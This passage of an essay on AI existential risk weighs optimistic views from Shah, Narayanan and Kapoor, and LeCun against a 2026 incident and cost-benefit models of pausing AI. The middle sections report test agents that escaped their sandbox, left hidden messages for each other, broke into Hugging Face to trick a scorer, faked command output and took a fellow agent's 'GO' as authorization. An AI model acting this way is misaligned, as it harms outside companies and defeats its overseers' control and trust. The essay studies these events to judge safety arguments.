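Rohin Shah, who questioned whether advanced AI had to be an agent at all, belongs to the second group. He explained why in an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if the people most worried about the distant future made no further effort to prevent it. He assumed that the safety work already done would remain and that conscientious AI researchers would carry on.

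Shah's main reason was that AI improves gradually, so he expected systems to fail in less serious ways before they could cause extinction. He expected researchers to learn from these early failures and fix their causes, rather than patch the symptoms and release the systems again. As a precedent, he cited the great deal of research on fairness that followed once someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and he thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm.

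Shah applied the same reasoning to deception. An AI that set out to destroy humanity would have to deceive people, or they would see what it was doing and switch it off. He would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, less capable system trying to deceive people.

The interviewers asked whether competition would push developers to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah thought this "somewhat untrue". He argued that a country threatening nuclear war threatens somebody else, whereas an AI that wiped out humanity would also kill its makers, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. He also doubted that developers were racing towards a point at which the winner would take everything.

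Shah also gave two weaker reasons. AI systems might become easier to understand as they improved, because they would use concepts that people also find useful, such as objects, causes and deception. And in the classic arguments for catastrophe, a powerful intelligence has a separate goal plugged into it, but to Shah a trained network looked more like a bundle of habits. He said this mostly lowered his confidence in the arguments for doom and did little to show that AI would be safe.

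Shah's estimate covers only the risk from AI systems that pursue their own goals against people. It excludes misuse, as well as a future he thought entirely possible, in which people gradually hand the economy over to machines until they have no say in it. He told the interviewers that 90 percent felt far too confident, since nobody can predict the future.

Suppose people plan to correct faults as they find them, and ten separate faults turn up on the way to superintelligence, each of which would be fatal if it survived. To have a 90 percent chance of eliminating all ten, they must catch and properly repair each one with a probability of about 99 percent (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If they manage only 90 percent each time, the chance falls to 35 percent. This calculation is too pessimistic, because people get better with practice and a second safeguard may catch what the first one missed. Still, anyone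 who relies on correction needs such faults to be very rare or repairs to be very reliable.

### What would change Shah's mind

Most of Shah's confidence came from assuming that progress would be gradual. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70 percent or perhaps more, though he trusted that number even less than the other. He said he might also change his mind if historical cases, or studies of how AI researchers behave, showed that the field would not deal with problems as they arose. He could not think of any plausible evidence that would convince him that an AI would turn on people without having tried to deceive them before.

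Shah now leads Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In an interview recorded in December 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said he still thought catastrophe from misaligned AI was plausible, but had found no argument strong enough to make him expect it.

Shah argued that developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week, or perhaps a month at most, so a model accidentally taught to cheat will probably learn to grab whatever reward it can get in that time. Taking over the world becomes a useful step only for a model with a much longer-term ambition. He did not rule out that cheating on short tasks might grow into such an ambition, but he didn't think it was the natural prediction.

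Shah gives little weight to how helpful and obedient today's models are, though optimists often point to it. He became worried because people may one day have to supervise systems whose reasoning they can't follow, and that problem has hardly arisen yet.

According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Shah expects progress to stay smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it. But if AI supplies the labour, that progress could still be very fast in calendar time. This is a problem for the 2019 argument, because people need days and weeks to investigate a failure. Shah answers that AI would speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research, since the two look much alike. He is less hopeful about governance, which needs different skills and where people may not use AI to work faster.

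Shah also said that a product like Google's Gemini is hard to change because a single model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly cause it to fail several others. A company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, even when it cares about safety.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor base their optimism on how slowly society adopts new technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate, possibly superintelligent species. They did not mean that AI would be unimportant, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable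 either.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a company invents a better language model, someone turns it into a research tool for lawyers, and law firms eventually adopt the tool. Most of the recent progress in AI is invention. Diffusion takes much longer because organizations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators, which gives everyone else time to adapt.

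The essay also answers the fear of machines with the wrong goals. Before people let a system make important decisions, it has to perform reliably in less important ones, and a machine that badly misread its instructions would fail at those first. Shah's argument is similar, but in the essay's version customers do much of the checking.

Misuse requires a different argument, because criminals can use AI without waiting for organizations to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, and recommended resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that it does not depend on one barrier. They opposed emergency restrictions on what AI companies may release. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons with enormous effort, through treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force, and they succeeded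 partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can catch up within months. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, assumes that inspectors could monitor AI chips much as they monitor uranium.

In 2026 they said more about what could prove them wrong. Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a major machine learning conference, that the framework is correct unless something in the future breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organization that will, among other things, look for early signs of such a break. In its founders' first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. The founders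 think AI is improving much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones.

Anthropic's experiment with a team of safety research agents fits this distinction, because the agents had a score to aim for. But AI could speed up research a great deal even if people still chose the problems. That would be an exception to the case for normality, and the frontier companies are working hard to achieve such a speedup.

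### LeCun and the comparison with jets

Yann LeCun signed the 2015 letter on beneficial AI. He has since left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs. He rejects premise 1, and responded to the alarm in autumn 2026 by saying he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the recent escapes of AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated computer environments where developers test models (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*).

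On 12 October LeCun told journalists in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He thought current systems were too limited to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduced what people already know. He didn't expect a machine that could dominate everyone to arrive suddenly, because AI advances gradually in many fields. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

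Michael I. Jordan, one of the most influential researchers in machine learning, mostly agrees. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called superintelligence a "science-fiction term" and thought it very harmful for talk of it to dominate public debate. He attributed much of the alarm to naive 25-year-olds at AI companies who have never built real products. That may be true of some of the people who are alarmed, but not of Hinton, Bengio or Russell.

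LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is large, because they make up most of AI research. His comparison with jets has some merit, since flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and the industry had to act on what they found. But a crash kills the people on one aircraft, and everyone else can learn from it. The comparison therefore supports keeping the present direction only if the early AI disasters are small enough to learn from. It also assumes that companies have the proper standards in place.

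LeCun also wants to change what the field works on, to improve performance. He thinks language models understand too little of the physical world, and that researchers should build systems that can predict what will happen in it. He has a commercial interest in the belief that language models are limited, just as Amodei has a commercial interest in the belief that they are powerful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

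The incident that LeCun attributed to leaky sandboxes was the first serious test of Shah's argument. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack by having agents break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. To see what the models could do, the company used fewer safeguards than it does for its products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

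According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways around both restrictions. They left messages for each other in a shared internal system, got onto the internet through it, and began looking elsewhere for solutions to the test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using passwords exposed online and previously unknown flaws. They also gained full control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

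| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an outage, then closes one route and rebuilds the system |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
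| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board over the week to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most often they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it.

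Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so attacking a real company for days did not improve their scores.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the group was clearly attacking real infrastructure and that it should not join. Another hesitated for the same reason until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorization. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The agents did try to hide cheating from the scorer, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results from computer commands, though all of these were tests that a reader could easily spot.

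The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) observed that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

### What OpenAI found and changed

OpenAI traced the attack partly to the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had taught the models to persist, but not to stop when a task was impossible. Cheating had also become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and the training had rewarded some of it.

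When OpenAI later ran the models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of a hundred. The company already had programs that monitored models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to this test. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. So LeCun is right that better containment would probably have prevented this attack. But OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents still escaped through flaws its engineers did not know about, and more capable agents will presumably find more such flaws.

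OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It extended its monitoring, strengthened the isolation of its test environments, and began rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. It began training them to distrust unauthorized instructions, including those from other agents. Staff now have 30 minutes after a severe alert to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause whatever triggered it.

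These measures were expensive and addressed several causes. The company also published an embarrassing account of its failures and gave outsiders access to raw transcripts. A defender of the present direction could hardly ask for a better response after the attack.

The period before the attack is much less encouraging. Shah's critics had feared that developers would fix a problem superficially and then redeploy the system, and OpenAI did almost exactly this on 5 July. It closed one route, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the test. Within about three days the agents were communicating again. One team had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or grasp its importance. OpenAI began to stop the test about seven weeks after the first observation. By then the victim had detected the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools,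 which Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly count in favour of resilience.

No customer had adopted the main model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. This counts against another part of their argument, because slow diffusion delays the benefits of AI and the loss of jobs but offers little protection against an agent that attacks other companies from inside a laboratory.

Shah's prediction that training would produce short-term cheating, with no ambition to rule the world, held up well. The agents were only trying to score well on a test, but that was enough to make them seek passwords and administrator rights. OpenAI reported that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. Agents can evidently start acquiring power without a larger plan, although having one would give them a reason to keep that power.

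### Warnings and deadlines

Shah had expected developers to be careful because a catastrophe would hurt them too. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to warn that the company was not doing enough about security. The executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. Independent researchers also found several security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed.

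Shah could reply that executives who take risks with a security breach would not take the same risks with extinction. This is probably true of executives who believe that extinction is at stake. But the decision in the spring of 2026 was whether to delay a test over an engineer's complaint, and a future decision that did risk extinction might look just as ordinary.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, thinks competition drives every frontier company to spend too little on safety. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cites, among other evidence, that Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's partly through luck. The Decoder reported that METR, which Benton was about to join, had already recorded dozens of other cases across the major companies.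 In September OpenAI published further examples from its own tests, described in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026).

A long list of incidents can support either side, because it shows both that AI systems often do things their developers didn't intend and that people are catching them. Knowing how many cases have gone uncaught would settle the question, but that number is unknown.

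Other critics object to calling the agents "rogue". Ranjit Singh, who studies AI oversight, wrote in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) that the word hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warned in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it. By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the attack.

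If these critics are right, the incident was an industrial accident involving an unusual machine, and society has long experience using investigations and fines to correct negligent companies. But these methods are slow. Four months after the attack, the inquiries were still under way, while Amodei was worrying about what a more capable swarm could do within six to twelve months.

### Whether repairs reach the cause

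OpenAI now rewards its models for stopping when a task is broken. This may also help with quite different failures, depending on what the models learn from it. Three studies from 2026 provide relevant evidence.

In July, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026). They tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what people want or to do whatever its grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because the grader usually rewards what the developers asked for. So the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader would reward more often than the earlier ones did.

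The run included no safety training, so the result shows what reinforcement learning does to a model when nothing counteracts it, not how a finished product would behave. The Hugging Face agents, who spent days trying to satisfy a scorer they had misunderstood, behaved like an extreme case of the same thing. Such a model would be hard to correct by ordinary testing, because it would do well on any test it recognized as one. Its developers would learn little about what it does when nobody is grading.

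Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported more hopeful results in *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May. They trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often the models misbehaved. Training on situations much like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the models' scores on that test but not in separate audits, so the models had learned to do better on the test without becoming better behaved in general.

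Another kind of training taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though it looks less relevant to the test, in which the model itself is tempted to misbehave. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

This supports Shah's hope that researchers can find repairs that go deeper than the symptom. But it also shows how easily they could fool themselves, because the shallow repair improved scores too, and only a separate audit revealed the difference. A company with a release date to meet might skip the audit. The experiments also do not show whether the good behaviour would last in a much more capable model than those Anthropic tested, or through long reinforcement learning afterwards.

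On 3 December, researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), a mathematical account of why some behaviours become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts that making training more varied without using more computing will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

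A made-up example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts at tasks during training, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 10,000 chances to earn a reward, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards has 100,000, or ten times as many. With a thousand kinds of task, the trick has only 100 chances and the general habit still has 100,000, or a thousand times as many.

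If the prediction is right, one of developers' favourite remedies for misbehaviour may have a drawback. They often add a training environment that teaches the model to behave well in the kind of situation where it misbehaved, as OpenAI is doing for broken tasks and unauthorized instructions. Each addition may fix the intended fault but also make training slightly more varied, and so slightly more favourable to models that look for the grader. A real habit of following people's intentions would also work across many environments and might benefit in the same way, provided that the graders reward it reliably. This is still a prediction, and researchers don't yet know how strong the effect is in the largest training runs.

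### A 10 percent risk

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He considers current models low-risk, so his estimate is about the systems companies will build next. Benton, whom Hubinger managed, says Hubinger is sincere and points out that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost ten years, since long before anyone made money from language models.

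Benton has a similar fear, because within a couple of years companies may build agents that are smarter than any person, have different aims from their overseers, and are too capable for those overseers to contain. Benton's forecast, like Hubinger's number, is a personal judgement. People who work on a danger every day may understand it better than outsiders do, but those who didn't think it was serious would probably have chosen another job.

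Hubinger's figure is surprisingly close to Shah's, since Shah's 90 percent chance that AI will not wipe out humanity by working against it leaves a 10 percent chance that it will. Hubinger is still the more pessimistic of the two, because Hubinger's estimate covers ten years in which many people are trying to prevent that outcome, while Shah's has no deadline and assumes no special effort to prevent it. But even Shah, the best-known optimist in this debate, has never thought the danger was negligible, and a 10 percent chance of extinction is already enough for MIRI to want AI development stopped.

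### How far the first premise stands

Premise 1 claims that the risk is substantial and that ordinary correction will not remove it. Only people like LeCun and Jordan, who consider the catastrophe fictional, reject the first claim completely. Their best evidence is the weakness of current systems, which has become less convincing in the very fields AI researchers work in. Although nobody can prove a figure like 10 percent, there is no good reason on offer to put the risk so low that society could ignore it.

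The second claim is in more doubt. AI systems have failed in small ways before failing in large ones, as Shah expected, and in 2026 people found the failures, published them and changed expensive plans in response. The Hugging Face attack therefore doesn't prove that correction doesn't work. But correction came only after an outside company had been harmed, a shallow repair had failed, and executives had ignored warnings because of a deadline. Correction that late is good enough when the delay leads only to some stolen data, but if the system could have prevented its own correction, OpenAI would have needed to act on what its staff saw in May.

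Premise 1 is therefore a serious possibility that the evidence has made somewhat more likely, but it is not established. It would become much stronger if models kept seeking reward after developers tried the deeper training that Kutasov and colleagues describe, or if AI began to improve faster than people could investigate its failures. It would become weaker if companies started catching such behaviour before it did harm and outside auditors confirmed that the repairs held in new situations. METR and Redwood could not confirm this for OpenAI's repairs because their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and planned remedies from the investigation.

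The corrections made in 2026 also included measures that advocates of redirecting the field had been asking for. OpenAI halted some training, held back its largest run and moved researchers from other work to safety. Anyone who trusts ordinary correction must rely on companies to do this again, at greater expense, after the next warning.

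## What redirecting would cost and when the cost is worth paying

Society could lose more than it gained from a change of direction, even if the change made AI safer. The fourth premise of the argument for redirecting is that this would not happen, and nobody can judge that premise without some idea of what society would lose.

### What society would lose

The largest possible loss is in medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risks of AI against the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day, or 62 million a year. He expects that a superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. He points out that new treatments have to go through long clinical trials, so a pause next year would cause few deaths that year. Most of the deaths would come later, because the pause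 would delay each new treatment.

Society would also be poorer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) cite a forecast that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth. If that extra growth starts a year late, income in every later year will be about 0.6 to 3.6 percent lower.

The sums already at stake are large. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. In October, Fortune put capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The four total as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025, though not all of it is for AI.

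Most of this money is not a social cost. Customers who stopped paying OpenAI would keep their money and lose only what the service was worth to them beyond its price. The labour, land and electricity meant for data centres would go to other uses. But investors would lose a great deal, chipmakers and builders would lay people off, and Bostrom lists a recession among the ways a pause might go wrong.

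Scientists would feel a slowdown too. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, so some of the time saved only shifts the delay to testing. If new frontier models were halted, these scientists would keep the tools they already use but lose whatever better ones would have added.

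AI researchers would suffer a more personal loss. A ban on the most promising line of work in their field would make years of training much less valuable and limit their freedom to study what they like. It could also discourage work that isn't banned, because a university lawyer who is unsure whether a project is allowed will probably advise against it. Gans (2024), an economist who studies how fast society should adopt AI, cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 percent after it became possible that manufacturers' legal liability would be extended.

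A country that slowed down alone would also fall behind its rivals. Its rivals would gain part of what it lost, but the world as a whole would be worse off if the country that took the lead were less careful or used its advantage to threaten others.

The kinds of redirecting differ a good deal in what they would cost.

| Change | What society would give up | Who would pay most |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding AI on different principles | Years of progress while researchers replace methods that work, and some tasks that agents would have done | Companies with large investments in current models, and researchers whose skills lose their value |
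| Halting research towards superintelligence | Treatments and growth that only more capable AI could bring, and some freedom of inquiry | Old and sick people, AI researchers, investors |
| Pacing | The same benefits, months or a few years later | Seriously ill people, and any company that slows down when others don't |
| Moving a third of research budgets to safety | Some improvement in products | Shareholders and customers |

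### The break-even point in lives

The rule for premise 4 compares the cost of redirecting with the expected harm it averts. Measuring both in lives makes it easy to work out how far the probability of catastrophe has to fall for redirecting to be worth its cost.

Suppose developers delay AI by one year, and AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur annually. AI's medical benefits would all arrive a year later, so 6 million more people would die. Extinction would kill 8 billion. The expected number of lives saved by the delay equals the number lost if the delay cuts the probability of extinction by 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the required cut is 0.75 percentage points.

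| Length of delay | Needed cut in extinction risk if AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths | Needed cut if AI would have prevented all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.075 points | 0.75 points |
| 2 years | 0.15 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 years | 0.75 points | 7.5 points |
| 30 years | 2.25 points | 22.5 points |

The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is therefore easy to justify, provided that safety researchers can use it. A halt of thirty years, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, is much harder to justify. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and expects AI to abolish death could not support it on these terms, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than AI would have saved during those thirty years. Someone who agrees about the risk but expects medical advances from AI to prevent only a tenth of deaths could easily support it.

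All these thresholds assume that the delay holds. They double if there is an even chance that the delay will collapse after society has made the sacrifices for it.

Whether a year of research achieves enough is largely guesswork. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) assumed that a superintelligence built immediately would carry a 50 percent existential risk and that researchers would need about 50 years to solve alignment, an average reduction of one percentage point a year. That reduction would exceed both one-year thresholds.

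McAleese also noted that a delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could protect them from. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes hardly matter here, because they add only about 0.0001 percentage points of extinction risk a year, but engineered diseases could add far more. If such dangers added a hypothetical 0.1 percentage points for each year of waiting, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by 0.175 points instead of 0.075 to be worthwhile.

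The calculation so far includes only people alive today. Extinction, unlike a delay, would also prevent future generations from being born. If we count ten of those generations, each as large as the present population, the loss from extinction rises to 88 billion lives and the one-year threshold falls from 0.075 points to about 0.007.

Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower the threshold. Most people who die in a given year are old, and preventing a death might give them ten more years, while the average person alive has about 40 left. People would lose 6 million × 10 = 60 million years of life to the delay and 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion to extinction, so the threshold is about 0.019 percentage points. The threshold falls only if AI treats diseases without slowing ageing. If AI would give everyone a thousand years, each person who died waiting would lose as many years as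 each victim of extinction, and the threshold would go back to 0.075.

### How much risk is extra income worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher incomes. In the simpler of his two models, running advanced AI for *T* years raises each person's consumption from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). Here *g* is the growth rate, which he sets at 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. People should choose *T* to make

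e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

as large as possible, where *u*(*c*) is how good life is at consumption *c*, and being dead counts as zero.

Each further year brings more consumption and another chance of losing everything. It is worth continuing until

*u*(*c*) ÷ (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* ÷ *δ*,

where *u*′(*c*) is the benefit from a little more consumption. The left-hand side is what a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 10, so people should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10.

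How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which Jones represents by a number *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. When *γ* is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the average American's today. Well-being is then 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become.

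| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side is only 5, and people should stop at once whatever *γ* is. Jones says he made up both risk figures. With *γ* at 1, the change from 1 percent to 2 moves the best decision from continuing for 40 years to stopping immediately, and nobody can tell those two risks apart. The model therefore can't settle what anyone should do. It is more useful for showing which assumptions matter.

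In his other model, AI poses a risk of extinction only once, at launch. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite income, same lifespan | Infinite income, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
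| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite income would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, so if incomes would otherwise stand still, people should accept at most a one-in-seven (14 percent) risk of catastrophe to get it. With the discounting Jones uses, ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1 percent. The gain from longer lives isn't limited in this way, because a second century of life can be as good as the first. Most economists set *γ* above 1, so in this model the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medical advances that extend life.

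Jones also tried giving more weight to the future. With infinite income and *γ* at 2, this lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI didn't lengthen lives, but raised it from 30 to 91 percent if it did, since later generations would live longer too. In the break-even calculation, counting future generations instead made a delay easier to justify. The results differ because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, while a delay takes the longer life only from people who die in the meantime, and everyone born later still gets it. His high figures are therefore an argument against a permanent ban and have little bearing on a pause of a few years.

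He acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in an online commentary also called *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to the model. After correcting a programming error in August 2025, Houlden found more cases in which pausing was worthwhile.

### How much to spend on safety

Society could also pay for safety directly. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much of national income people should spend on making it less dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's national income per head.

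How much to spend then depends on what the money can achieve. In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent.

Because these inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income. But it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Under the main example's other assumptions, a risk of 0.1 percent would not justify any spending.

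Jones reaches these figures without counting future generations. Counting one, the same size as the present population, raises the figure in the main example from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point, that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning may be enough to justify concern about the largest risks.

For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The average answer in the simulations is about $2.3 trillion a year for the United States, three times what the four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The proposal to give safety a third of AI research budgets would cost far less, so it is hard to reject as too expensive. A stronger objection is that the money would buy very little safety,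 as it did in many of the simulations where the answer was zero.

### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has argued both for great patience and for haste. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he held that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. If civilization could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

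In 2026 he counted only the interests of people now alive, who don't have ten million years. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living for about 1,400 more years. Launching at once with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

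(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The two papers are compatible because they address the question for different groups of people. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also meant to analyse the interests of future people but left them out because the paper was already long. Anyone who cares about both groups needs a way to weigh their interests against each other, which the paper does not provide.

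Like Jones's limits, the 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait when safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one and *r* the rate at which the risk falls, the best wait is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

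or no wait at all if that comes out negative. Roughly speaking, people should wait for as long as another year removes more risk than it adds through ordinary deaths. With a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is only eight months.

That answer depends on an unrealistically high death rate. Bostrom gets *m*₀ by dividing 1 by the 40 years of life the average person has left, which gives 2.5 percent a year. Among eight billion people, that would be about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The average is 40 years because most people will die late, but the model spreads their deaths evenly over time. For a short delay, the actual rate of about 0.75 percent is a much better guide, and using it changes the results considerably.

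| Risk if launched today, falling by a tenth each year | Best wait with Bostrom's death rate | Best wait with the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | About 5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | About 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | About 20 years |

The waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, the correction changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting several years, even without counting future generations.

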